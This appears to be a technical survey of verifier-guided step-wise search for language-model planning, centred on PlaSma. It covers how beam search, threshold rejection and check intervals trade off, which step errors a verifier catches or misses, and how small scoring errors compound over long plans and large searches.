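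The generator's probability helped in one experiment and not in the other. The tasks may explain part of this. Xie and colleagues had their generator write short Python programs, and an unlikely line is perhaps more often wrong in code than in prose. The judges also differed, since Dalal and colleagues used a trained PRM and Xie and colleagues a prompted one. Mixing in the generator's probability may help less when the verifier is better, though neither experiment tests this directly. The scores may also be less useful for everyday plans, because on commonsense questions Xie and colleagues found that right and wrong answers received almost the same scores.

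### Ranking without a threshold

The search always keeps K plans, however low their scores. If the generator proposes only bad steps, the search keeps the least bad ones and continues from them. With K = 5, all three candidates in the toothbrush example would survive, including the repetition, unless extensions of other plans displaced them. The finished plan doesn't show whether the verifier gave every candidate a low score at some step.

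Ranking does have the advantage that the scores need only be in the right order. If the harmless step "start the water" gets a validity score of 0.5, a search with a minimum of 0.6 will always reject it, but a search that ranks steps will keep it if the alternatives score lower.

### What drops out of the ranking

The verifier's term covers only the newest step, so its scores for earlier steps no longer affect a plan's rank. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the generator gives two plans equal probability. Plan A has a first step with a validity of 0.20 and a second with 0.95, while Plan B has 0.85 and 0.90. If A gets through the first round, it outranks B in the second, since 0.95 is higher than 0.90. The generator's term covers the whole plan, so a low probability for an early step still lowers the plan's score in later rounds.

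Xie and colleagues instead multiply the scores over all the steps, which gives A 0.19 and B 0.77. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), a beam search with an ordinary PRM ranks each partial solution by its lowest step score so far, which gives A 0.20 and B 0.85. Both rules put B ahead, but a product falls with every step whose score is below 1, so it favours short plans over long ones. The minimum doesn't, but a single false reject lowers a plan's score until the end. Under PlaSma's rule, if the plan survives a false reject, its score is no longer affected one step later.

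Using only the latest score makes more sense when that score estimates the chance of success from this point on, because an earlier mistake should already have lowered it. Dalal and colleagues used a PRM of this kind. PlaSma's verifier reads the plan so far, so it could in principle mark down a step that follows a bad one. But its pseudo-negatives mostly seem to put a bad next step after a correct beginning, which would teach it little about plans that have already gone wrong.

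The same formula picks the final plan from the K complete ones, so the only verifier score that counts in that choice is the one for the last step. Many PlaSma plans end by restating the goal, as in "Brush all teeth", and the verifier probably gives such endings similar scores, which would leave the choice largely to the generator. The version of beam search in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) instead picks the finished solution with the highest accumulated verifier score.

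This search has no backtracking, so a dropped plan never returns. A plan ranked sixth at step 2 is lost even if all five survivors get into trouble at step 5. Xie and colleagues give lower-ranked plans some chance of staying by drawing the survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. They reduce the randomness as the solution grows. More randomness generally made the results worse for a single final answer, but it helped when they took a majority vote over many answers.

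*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes lookahead search, in which the generator writes up to k more steps after each candidate and the PRM's score at that later point decides whether the candidate stays. Beam search is the case k = 0. With an accurate PRM, looking ahead should give better estimates, and it addresses the problem of a sensible step that leads nowhere. However, the generator has to write much more text, and Chen and colleagues left lookahead out of their search because it had not performed best in the 2024 paper.

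### The cost of a seven-step plan

For a plan of seven steps with PlaSma's settings, the first step needs 10 verifier calls and each of the other six needs 5 × 10 = 50. The total is 310 calls if all the plans in the beam have seven steps. The generator also writes 310 steps, seven of which are in the final plan.

Each call takes fairly little compute, since the verifier reads a few short lines and returns one number. Writing the steps probably takes more. Ordinary beam search with K = 5, the baseline in *PLASMA*, writes five plans, or about 35 steps. The guided search has a verifier and also about nine times as many steps to choose from, so some of its measured gain in plan quality may come from the larger and more varied choice.

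### Rejecting steps below a threshold

A search can also set a fixed threshold and generate a new candidate only when the current one scores below it. This should take less computation than writing 50 candidates to keep five if most candidates are good, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in one case in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* They sampled 27 next steps for an unfinished solution and had the generator finish the solution 16 times from each. The median step led to a right answer in 94% of the attempts, and only two of the 27 did so in half or fewer.

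Self-Step Rejection generates one candidate step at a time, and a judge scores it. If the score reaches the threshold, the step joins the solution. Otherwise the generator tries again from the same point. After a set number of failed attempts at a step, the method accepts the best-scoring one, and once the total number of rejections reaches a limit, it accepts every step. The judge is a small set of additional weights that the researchers trained on top of the generator and switch on only for scoring. They trained it partly on pairs of good and bad steps that continue the same unfinished solution. A search needs a judge that can tell such steps apart, and a judge can score well on a test set of steps from different problems without this ability, for instance by recognising which problems are hard.

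The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt.

| Generator | Single attempt | Self-Step Rejection | PRM picks one of 8 solutions | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.2×) | 54.6% (8.1×) | 62.4% (8.1×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.4×) | 24.2% (8.1×) | 30.2% (8.1×) |
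| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.3×) | 58.1% (7.3×) | 70.6% (7.3×) |

These are large gains for 20 to 40% more text, but they depend on the judge. LATTS, which rejects steps using an external verifier, scored 56.2%, 24.8% and 56.3% with the same three generators, about the same as a single attempt. With gpt-oss-20b, rejecting steps at random scored 60.3%, more than LATTS. Three of the five benchmarks are contests with only about 30 problems each, so a difference of a few points may be luck.

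Using a threshold can waste effort in a way that ranking does not. *Arbitrage* (2025) discusses systems in which a small model drafts each step and a larger one rewrites any step that scores below a fixed threshold. The larger model rewrites the step whether or not it is likely to do better, so the effort is wasted if the step is simply hard. The same problem arises when one model retries its own step. A threshold also doesn't fully solve the problem of having only bad candidates. When Self-Step Rejection runs out of attempts, it keeps the least bad step, as ranking does. To avoid that, a system would have to be able to stop and return no plan.

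The two rules can work together. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (2025), a small model writes 2N candidate steps, the search discards those that don't exceed a threshold, and if more than N are left, it keeps the best N. Each new threshold is a weighted average of the old one and the best score at the latest step so, unlike a fixed threshold, it adjusts to problems where all the scores are low.

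### Choosing among complete plans

The simplest alternative to pruning is to generate N complete plans and score each one, which is known as best-of-N. PlaSma's search writes 310 steps, enough for 44 complete seven-step plans. A verifier that gives each plan one score would need 44 calls instead of 310, and it could check whether the person ever undresses before the shower.

How well this works depends on how often the generator gets a whole plan right. If steps are independent and 80% accurate, about one seven-step plan in five is entirely correct, and 44 attempts will almost certainly include several. For 30-step plans the share falls to about one in 800, and 44 attempts will usually include none. Pruning along the way should therefore help more with long plans. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, where their search improved accuracy by 5.5 points for solutions of fewer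 than seven steps and by 9.8 points for those of nine or more.

The search that solved 80.2% of GSM8K used about 27,700 tokens per problem, while a majority vote over complete answers solved 80.4% with 7,400. With a smaller generator and only two candidates per path, the search solved 46.1% with 12,600 tokens, and the vote solved 41.8% with 13,900. On two sets of commonsense questions, the search was 0.4 points behind the vote while using a similar number of tokens. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the shorter chains of reasoning, which leave fewer errors for a step-by-step check to prevent.

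*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for pruning, finding that beam search has an advantage over choosing among complete answers. But the beam search it studies prunes using estimates of the generator's own token probabilities, and an external reward model scores only the finished answer. This differs considerably from PlaSma, where a trained verifier scores every step.

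### Checking every few steps

For their comparison of checking intervals, Chen and colleagues built Variable Granularity Search, or VG-Search. It checks after every g steps, so g = 1 gives beam search, and setting g to the length of the whole solution gives best-of-N. One round works like this:

1. The verifier scores all the candidates, and the search keeps the best K.
2. The generator extends each of these K by g − 1 steps, without any check.
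3. The generator then writes N alternative next steps for each, and these are the candidates for the next round.

The generator writes the unchecked steps only for candidates that survive a check, which saves it from writing long continuations for candidates that are about to be dropped. For a solution of L steps checked every g steps, the generator writes K · (g − 1 + N) · L/g steps and the verifier makes K · N · L/g calls. With K = 16, N = 4 and L = 12, checking every step takes 768 written steps and 768 calls, while checking every third step takes 384 written steps and 256 calls.

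Chen and colleagues first found that, in more than half of the cases they measured, a PRM's score moved by less than 1% of its range over two steps. They then chose g separately for each level of problem difficulty and each budget, using 250 practice problems, and tested the result on 500 competition problems. The generator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion. In the table, the budget is the number of generations per problem, and the last column compares the estimated computation with that of beam search.

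| Budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | VG-Search, g chosen for accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 59% |

Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, and a reduction in computation of over 52%. The 3.6-point gain comes from choosing g on the test problems themselves. When g is chosen on the practice problems, the largest gain over best-of-N is 3.2 points. The reduction in computation comes from a second strategy, which is to look for the largest g that loses no accuracy. At a budget of 128, this strategy reached 89.9% accuracy with 46% of beam search's computation.

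VG-Search has only a small lead over Diverse Verifier Tree Search, a better kind of beam search that splits the beam into separate branches so that one approach can't fill it. Diverse Verifier Tree Search scored between 89.2% and 89.7%. At a budget of 128, VG-Search was ahead by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. VG-Search also had each problem's difficulty label, which the benchmark supplies but a user's request would not. Its saving in computation is a more solid result than its lead in accuracy.

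How often to check depends on the problems, the compute budget and the size of the verifier. Among the 500 problems, harder ones needed more frequent checks, especially on a small budget. Yet on AIME, a set of still harder competition problems, checking less often tended to work better at medium and large budgets, even with a weak generator. Chen and colleagues suggest that those problems benefit from a broader search, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable there. A larger verifier that checked every second step did better than a small one that checked every step when there was computation to spare, but worse on a tight budget.

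Checking only every g steps, as VG-Search does, would be risky in PlaSma without other changes. VG-Search ranks solutions by the latest PRM score, which may reflect a mistake made two steps earlier, but PlaSma's verifier judges only the newest step. With g = 3, two of every three steps would enter the plan unchecked, and no later score would cover them. One could also run the verifier on the skipped steps and combine the scores, which would save some of the writing but fewer of the checks.

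## Which errors the verifier catches and which it misses

PlaSma's verifier seems to help most with steps that repeat an earlier one or come too soon. It helps less when a plan leaves something out, and it has no obvious way to detect that a step ignores a condition attached to the goal.

### Ratings with and without the verifier

Brahman and colleagues asked people to rate plans for 250 goals from 1 to 5 on order, completeness (whether the plan contains the necessary steps, which the paper calls coverage) and overall quality. With ordinary beam search, plans from the generator with 770 million parameters averaged 3.64 for order and 3.18 for completeness. Using the verifier with step-wise search instead raised those averages to 4.55 and 4.25, and overall quality also rose. These gains closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score for order and a little under 60% of it for completeness.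 The generator with 11 billion parameters gained less, presumably because its plans had fewer faults to begin with.

Brahman and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals only for overall quality, but we can limit the uncertainty in the ratings for order and completeness. Scores between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2, so the 95% margin of error for an average over 250 plans is at most 1.96 × 2 / √250, or about 0.25. The margins for two such averages add up to at most about 0.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the small generator's gains of 0.91 for order and 1.07 for completeness.

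It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the verifier, because the step-wise search also has far more candidate steps to choose from than the baseline. Drawing some of them at random can break a repetitive loop even without a verifier. Brahman and colleagues don't report the natural control, which is the same step-wise search with α set to 1, so that it keeps plans based on the generator's probability alone. When Dalal and colleagues guided a search this way, it gained almost nothing or did worse, so the verifier probably accounts for much of the gain. But their generators were newer and much larger than PlaSma's smallest one, and probably produced fewer loops for random sampling to break.

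The small generator gained more in completeness than in order, which is surprising for a verifier that reads one candidate step at a time. This is partly because raters also had to lower the completeness rating for repeated or irrelevant steps, so removing five duplicate toothbrushes from a plan would raise its score even if nothing were added. Removing a repeat can also make the plan itself more complete, because once the search deletes it, the generator may well propose a missing item next, such as toothpaste.

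### Plans that run but don't reach the goal

VirtualHome, the simulated household, allows a stricter test because a program can run the plans. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures, executability and correctness. A plan is executable if the simulator can parse every step and every step meets its preconditions. For example, the agent must open the fridge before taking milk from it. A plan is correct if people judge that it accomplishes the task. A plan that sends the agent wandering around the house is highly executable but usually incorrect.

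With the verifier, the average executability of PlaSma's plans for 88 household tasks rose from 76.4% to 94.2%, but the share of correct plans rose only from 41.4% to 43.7%, or about two more plans. With so few tasks, the margin of error on that share is about ten points either way, so the verifier may have improved correctness by several points or not at all. An improvement as large as the 18-point gain in executability would probably have been detectable. Since executability with the verifier was 50 points higher than correctness, at least half of the plans ran without achieving their goal.

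The difference makes sense because the verifier reads only the plan so far. Earlier steps determine whether the fridge is open, but whether a plan is correct also depends on steps that the generator hasn't written yet and may never write. Suppose the task is to watch TV, and the plan has the agent go to the living room, find the sofa and sit down. Each step is fine, and the plan fails only if it stops there or moves on to something else.

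Huang and colleagues saw a similar split between executability and correctness with a different method. They replaced each step from the language model with the most similar action the simulator allows, before the model wrote the next one. Together with better-chosen examples in the prompt, this raised executability from 18% to 79%, but correctness fell somewhat, probably because the most similar allowed action did not always match what the original step meant. PlaSma's verifier, by contrast, seems to have raised executability without reducing correctness.

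### Steps in the wrong order

To detect that a step comes too early, the verifier must identify what the step requires and check whether the plan so far supplies it. For example, suppose the generator proposes "Put the cake in the oven" before any step has turned the oven on. The plan so far contains the evidence needed to detect this error, and the reordered plans in PlaSma's training data contain many similar cases.

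If the verifier accepts that step, its next chance to catch the error comes when the generator proposes "Preheat the oven". Accepting this later step leaves the plan in the wrong order, but rejecting it leaves the oven off. The search can't go back and move a step, so a strict verifier may turn an ordering mistake into a missing step, which is worse.

The verifier also has to distinguish a required order from a customary one. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on this distinction with 2,840 yes-or-no questions about 57 recipes, such as whether step 8 must happen before step 10. The recipes are annotated to show which steps depend on which, and half the questions are about pairs of steps that could go in either order.

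When the models answered without explaining, the best had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Having the models explain their answers raised the best score to 0.73, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80. These models are old now, but the direction of their mistakes is still useful to know. Without explanations, GPT-4o recognised 92% of the real dependencies but only 19% of the independent pairs, wrongly reporting a dependency in the other 81%. Lal and colleagues then swapped the independent steps in the recipes and asked the same questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time, which suggests that it often treated the order on the page as a required order.

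PlaSma's verifier is probably also prone to false rejects, because its training data include harmless swaps labeled as invalid.

Lal and colleagues also sorted 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by cause. In 40% of them, the model overlooked a dependency that runs through an intermediate step. One question was whether the flour must be mixed before the shortcakes are moved to a rack to cool. The model answered no because the baking comes in between, although there would be nothing to cool if nobody had mixed the flour. A step verifier can often avoid this problem. It can check that cooling follows baking and that baking follows mixing, and it needs to work out the whole chain only when one of those links is missing.

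*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates more recent models on several tests built from 6,885 wikiHow procedures. The models were prompted general-purpose models, not trained step verifiers, so the scores indicate how hard these judgements are, not how well a verifier like PlaSma's makes them. The table gives results for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Fills a marked gap | Finds a planted wrong step | Restores the exact order | Writes a valid plan |
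|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 73.6% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2% | 71.1% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.5% | 57.3% | 48.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 56.9% | 45.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 48.0% | 16.0% | 53.6% |

A plan counts as valid in the last column if a small judging model found no fault that would keep a person from reaching the goal. This judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of 200 plans.

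In the ordering test, the model receives all the steps of a procedure, shuffled, and must restore the original order. The best score was 63.0%, but accuracy fell steeply as procedures got longer. GPT-5.6-sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps.

Compounding errors alone would produce about that much decline. Putting a shuffled list of n steps in order takes n − 1 choices, because the last step has only one place left. If the model made each choice correctly 86.8% of the time, it would order a four-step procedure correctly 65% of the time and a nine-step one 32% of the time. Both results are close to the measured figures, given that the typical procedure has four steps. The calculation is rough, since the first choice has more options in a long list than in a short one.

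The score requires an exact match, but a different order may still be valid. A plan that swapped the order of two ingredients would fail the test but could still produce the cake. On a measure that gives credit for a partly correct order, GPT-5.6-sol still scored 76.6 out of 100 on the longest procedures. People don't agree on a single sequence either. When Huang and colleagues compared programs that different people had written for the same household task, the longest sequence of steps that any two programs shared, in the same order, was at most about half the length of the longer program.

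### Repeated steps

Repetition is the easiest fault to detect, because the earlier step is already in the plan. A few lines of ordinary code could catch an exact repeat, such as the second "Get toothbrush".

A learned verifier is more useful when a repeated step is worded differently, but PlaSma's doesn't always prevent such repeats. Its improved plan for brushing teeth still includes "Grab toothbrush". Either the verifier gave this step a decent score, or the step scored badly and was kept because the alternatives were no better.

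Some plans also need to repeat a step. Rahmani and colleagues give their judging model several worked examples, and in one of them a person decorates terracotta pots by painting them, letting them dry, adding a second coat and letting them dry again. PlaSma's recipe labels every repetition it creates as invalid, so its verifier would probably give the second drying a low score if it were worded like the first. The second coat explains why the pots need to dry again, but the verifier is unlikely to have learned to take that into account unless enough of the human-written plans in its training data include such repetitions. The judging model has an easier task because it can compare the plan with a reference. Its instructions count a repetition as a fault only if the reference plan doesn't have the same one.

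### Missing steps

Brahman and colleagues sorted the faults that remained in plans produced by the search with the verifier. Missing steps were generally the most common, but unnecessary steps were slightly more common when the multitask version of the 11-billion-parameter generator planned under an added condition. These counts don't show how many missing steps the verifier prevented, because they include no plans written without it.

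A verifier that scores one proposed step can detect an omission only through its effect on that step. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) includes a plan for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment. Before selling to an outsider, the owner has to notify the co-owners and wait 30 days in case one of them wants to buy the share. In the generated plan, the owner notifies them, has a notary prepare the final agreement and then signs it without waiting the 30 days.

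A verifier should accept a step that prepares the agreement during the 30-day waiting period, since only the signing has to wait. But nothing in the plan before the signing mentions a waiting period, so the verifier can reject that step only if it has learned the rule elsewhere. Chang and colleagues started from the usual approach in mathematics, which marks the failure at the first incorrect step, but found that step difficult to locate automatically in plans that a computer can't execute. They therefore ask whether the procedure contains any critical failure, meaning a fault that prevents the goal or makes the instructions unusable.

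Other omissions don't make any later step impossible. One procedure in Rahmani and colleagues' collection makes cake flour from all-purpose flour by replacing two tablespoons of it with cornstarch and sifting the mixture. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a plan to measure the flour, sift it several times and store it in an airtight container, but left out the cornstarch. Every step can be carried out without cornstarch, so a verifier that checked only whether each step was possible would accept the plan, even though the result would still be all-purpose flour.

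Even a verifier that had learned the recipe would need to judge when to lower the score for the missing cornstarch. The cornstarch could still come after the first sifting, so a low score at that point would be premature. The omission becomes clear only when the flour goes into the container. In general, a missing step takes longer to detect when it could go in more places in the plan.

If the missing step belongs at the very end, there is no later step to score, and the only mistake is stopping too early. In PlaSma, the generator determines when the plan ends, and Brahman and colleagues describe no validity score for stopping. Huang and colleagues' program stopped when more than half of the sampled next steps were empty or when the best available action scored below a threshold, but neither rule tests whether the plan has reached its goal.

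PlaSma's training plans end by restating the goal, which may help the verifier catch plans that end too early. A restatement that comes too early resembles a pseudo-negative in which the plan skips ahead, so the verifier may give it a low score. This works only if the generator also ends its plans by restating the goal.

A more direct solution would be to treat stopping as a candidate step. The same human-written plans could supply the examples, with "stop" labelled valid after the complete plan and invalid after a plan missing its last few steps. Some labels would be wrong because people include unnecessary final steps, but the examples would take almost no effort to make.

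The verifier can only choose among the steps the generator proposes. If none of the ten candidates mentions cornstarch, the verifier can't add it to the plan.

The gap-filling results in the table suggest that recognising a missing step is difficult even with much more help. In that test, the model sees the steps before and after a marked gap and chooses among four candidates, so guessing gives 25%. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 78.2% of the time, while Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing. Qwen3 14B did write valid plans for about two thirds of the goals, so a model that can write a reasonable plan evidently can't always tell which step is missing from one.

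Rahmani and colleagues also ran a version that hides only the last step. This is closer to a step verifier's task because the model sees just the goal and the steps so far. Qwen3 14B chose correctly 53.9% of the time on this version, so its poor result on gaps doesn't come from a general inability to choose among four options. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on both versions.

A plan can also omit a detail within a step. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a generated plan for making glazed nuts in a slow cooker says to cook on low heat until the glaze thickens. The reference procedure cooks the nuts on high for 15 minutes with the lid on, then on low for two to three hours with the lid off. Chang and colleagues count the missing times and settings as a critical failure. None of the main corruptions used to train PlaSma's verifier makes a step vaguer, so they did not specifically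 train it to recognize steps that sound sensible but are too vague to follow.

### Steps from another plan

An off-topic step is usually wrong regardless of the steps before it, so rejecting it mainly requires knowledge of what the goal involves. It is unclear whether PlaSma's verifier can do this, because its main pseudo-negatives include no off-topic steps. The human raters answered a question about topic, but Brahman and colleagues did not report the results.

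Steps from a similar task are harder to recognise. For their detection test, Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of each procedure with a step from another procedure in the same wikiHow category, so that a model couldn't find it by subject alone. Gemini 3 Flash did best, identifying the replacement in 71.1% of procedures, compared with 48.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A random guess would be right 25% of the time in a four-step procedure.

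The test is easier than checking a plan as the generator writes it, because the model sees the whole procedure, including the steps after the replacement, and is told that one step is incorrect. A step verifier has neither piece of information when it judges a candidate step. But a verifier can train on thousands of examples of the errors it will meet, and these models had no such training.

Some of the apparent failures may also come from faults in the procedures. People checked 200 of the edited procedures in the collection and, by majority vote, judged 81.5% of them correct. The others might have had an unnecessary step, a missing step or a questionable order before the replacement. A model could then point to a real fault and still be marked wrong.

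The position of the wrong step mattered too. Gemini 3 Flash found it 64.9% of the time when it came first and 77.0% when it came last. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, found it 27.2% and 59.7% of the time. Rahmani and colleagues caution that the groups contain different procedures, so position may not be the whole explanation. If position does matter, a step verifier is likely to have even more trouble with early errors, because it can check the first step only against the goal, whereas the models in this test could also read the later steps.

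The effect of procedure length on detection varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 68.5% on four-step procedures to 80.3% on those with nine or more steps, perhaps because the surrounding steps made the odd one easier to notice. Qwen3 4B fell from 51.1% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight. More preceding steps might therefore help a strong verifier but make a weak one less accurate, although the procedures also differed in ways other than length.

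The verifier learns to accept some unnecessary steps that fit the goal. PlaSma's recipe labels such steps invalid only if they repeat something. It labels the ones in human-written plans, such as deciding to take a shower, valid because a person wrote them.

### Conditions that change which steps are valid

PlaSma also generates plans for goals with an added condition, which can make an ordinary step wrong. Brahman and colleagues print several plans that failed in this setting. One had to allow for a shaky hand, and another put the person's cane in a backpack. Putting things in a backpack is normal in many plans, but packing the cane is a mistake if the person needs it to walk. The verifier can't infer that from the words of the step alone.

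According to Brahman and colleagues, the verifier reads the goal, the plan so far and the candidate step. They don't list the condition as a separate input, though it may have been part of the goal's text. Even if it was, the verifier learned from plans without conditions, so it had no examples of a condition making a normal step invalid.

In that case, the verifier may give higher scores to steps that break the condition. It would probably score "Drive home from work" highly even if the person wanted to shower at the gym, because the step closely resembles a valid training example. PlaSma reduces this risk by giving the generator more weight when a plan must meet a condition, but this also reduces the verifier's influence on errors it can detect, such as repetitions.

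The training data could probably be improved without new human labels. Brahman and colleagues also built a dataset, CoPlan, that pairs conditions with revised plans. If the input included the condition, the steps of a revised plan could serve as valid examples and the steps removed in revision as invalid ones. "Drive home from work" would then be valid for the ordinary shower and invalid for the shower at the gym. Some removed steps would still be harmless, so some of the "invalid" labels would be wrong, as they are for some of PlaSma's existing pseudo-negatives.

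## How wrong scores spoil long plans and large searches

A verifier that judges most single steps correctly can still ruin a plan, because the search relies on it at every step and for every candidate. A longer plan gives the verifier more chances to reject a good path, and a larger search gives it more chances to score a bad candidate too high.

### Small error rates, repeated

Suppose only one path is good, and at each step the search has an independent 5% chance of wrongly dropping it. The path then survives 8 steps with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and 20 steps with probability 36%. PlaSma's search cannot recover from such a mistake because it never returns to a path it has dropped.

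Assuming a single good path is pessimistic for errands and chores, where a person can often do any of several things next. Suppose every step offers two good candidates, and the search drops each independently with a 5% chance. It would lose both at any given step 0.25% of the time, and would still have a good path after 20 steps in 95% of cases.

False accepts do more damage when good candidates are scarce. If a verifier accepts 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, an accepted step has a 63% chance of being good when 30% of the candidates are good, but only a 31% chance when 10% are. Acceptance is therefore least reliable when the generator produces few good candidates, which is also when the plan most needs checking.

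The risk of choosing a bad candidate also grows with the number of bad candidates. If each has a 2% chance of scoring above the good one, at least one of 10 does so 18% of the time. For 50 bad candidates, about the size of PlaSma's search at each step, the figure is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

None of these rates can be worked out from the 78% F1 score of PlaSma's verifier. The lenient and strict verifiers compared earlier both have that F1 when half the candidates are good. When 30% are good, 45% of the steps the lenient one accepts are good, compared with 83% for the strict one. F1 also depends only on which side of a cut-off each score falls. PlaSma's search ranks the candidates, so its results depend on how often a bad step gets one of the very highest scores, and this can differ greatly between two verifiers with the same F1.

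Keeping more plans can greatly reduce the risk. A search that keeps five plans loses the good path only if at least five bad candidates outrank it. The table gives the chance of losing the path when one good candidate competes with 50 bad ones.

| How the verifier errs | One plan kept, one step | Five plans kept, one step | Five plans kept, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bad candidate has a 2% chance of outranking the good one | 64% | 0.3% | 6% |
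| Each has a 10% chance | 99.5% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Five groups of ten near-copies, and each group has a 2% chance | 10% | 10% | 87% |

A wider beam protects the good path very well when high scores for bad steps are rare and independent, but much less well when they are common. Near-copies remove most of this protection, because a verifier that overrates one wording of a mistake will probably overrate the other nine, and they fill all five places in the beam. For a search that keeps a single plan, near-copies lower the risk, because the 50 candidates give only five separate chances for the verifier to overrate a mistake. Real candidates are probably somewhere between independent and identical.

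Errors can also be correlated across steps. A verifier that wrongly penalizes an unusual but harmless order of actions may reject the same plan at several points. If the whole 5% risk fell on one plan in 20, the other 19 would survive at any length, so 95% of plans would survive 20 steps instead of 36%. However, running the search again wouldn't save the rejected plan, because the verifier would make the same mistake.

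### The best score among many

The 2% chance above is an invented constant. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) instead derive the risk from a model of the scores. They treat each score as the sum of a partial solution's true value, a systematic bias and normally distributed random noise. From this they prove a lower bound on the chance that the top score goes to a partial solution that can no longer reach the right answer. The bound rises with the number of such dead ends among the candidates and falls as the true gap between good and bad candidates grows relative to the noise.

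Suppose a verifier's scores are noisy but have no systematic bias, and the true value of one good candidate is two standard deviations of that noise above that of every bad one. A single bad candidate outscores the good one about 8% of the time. The best of 10 bad candidates does so 34% of the time, and the best of 50 does so 59%. The verifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but the search picks the highest score, and among many candidates that score often belongs to one the verifier has badly overrated.

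More candidates also help, because the generator is more likely to propose a good step. If one proposal in ten is good, a set of 10 contains no good step 35% of the time, while a set of 50 contains none only 0.5% of the time. The additional good candidates will also sometimes get high scores by chance. So the theory shows only that some of the benefit of a larger search is lost, not that a larger search must do worse. How much is lost depends on the generator, because a weak one adds mostly bad candidates.

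As in the simple arithmetic, the probabilities of getting through each step multiply. For a search that keeps one path, the probability of staying on a good path to the end is at most the product of the upper bounds for each step. Keeping w paths changes these bounds, because w bad candidates must now outrank every good one for the search to lose all good paths, but the bounds still multiply.

Joo and Klabjan assume that scores are noisiest at the beginning of a solution, when the answer is still far away. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found some evidence for this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. The correlation between a PRM's scores and whether the solution ended correctly was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is bad for a search because it makes its most consequential choices early, when the scores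 are least informative.

### A small bias in a long text

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct examples in which the damage comes from a small, regular error in the scores rather than from random noise.

In the simplest example, a generator writes a text of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A text is acceptable if it contains no c. The ideal score for an unfinished text is the chance that the generator will finish it acceptably, which is (2/3)^(H − h) after h letters without a c, and zero once a c has appeared. If each letter is picked with a probability proportional to the generator's probability times the ideal score of the lengthened text, every acceptable text is equally likely.

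If the verifier overrates every text that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε, the method picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. For ε = 0.1 that is 52.4%, a small bias at each step. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the text's length H, while the natural variation in their number grows only with √H, so the distortion grows roughly as ε√H until it approaches its maximum.

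The usual measure of such a distortion is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With ε = 0.1, it is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. With 10,000 letters, you could tell a biased text from an unbiased one almost every time by counting its a's.

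All of these texts are still acceptable, so the bias reduces variety but not correctness. That wouldn't matter to someone who needs one valid plan, but it would if a user needs the rare kind of text or a later check depends on seeing different kinds. The method in the example chooses letters at random, which keeps the bias small at each step. A search that kept only the highest-scoring text would produce only a's, however small ε was.

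In the other example, the score arrives one step late. The generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, but in the target distribution each letter is a one 73% of the time. The verifier gives each text the score that was correct before its last letter was added. Both candidates for the next letter therefore get the same score, so the guidance has no effect and the output contains 50% ones. This happens even though each late score is within a factor of two of the correct one.

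The cake-flour plan without cornstarch has a similar problem. A search that can only add steps to the end of the plan can't correct the omission by the time it lowers a score.

Beam search can fail even when every score is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an example that can be illustrated with texts of 20 digits, each a zero or a one. A text that starts with a one always earns a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with a zero earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all zeros, and 0 otherwise. A random generator writes those ten zeros once in 1,024 attempts, so the average reward after an initial zero is 1/1,024, half the reward after an initial one. Beam search therefore prefers texts that start with a one. Even if it keeps 512 texts, it has dropped every text starting with a zero by the tenth digit, and it ends with a reward of 1/512. Drawing texts with a probability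 proportional to the generator's probability times the reward would earn at least 1/3 on average. Beam search fails here because the scores measure the average reward when the generator continues by itself, whereas a search that kept the initial zero could have selected the ten final zeros.

### A search that can step back

The late score is still useful because it shows whether the previous letter was good. To use it, a search has to be able to undo that letter. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes erases the last letter instead of adding one. A "letter" here can be a token or a longer piece of text, such as a step in a plan.

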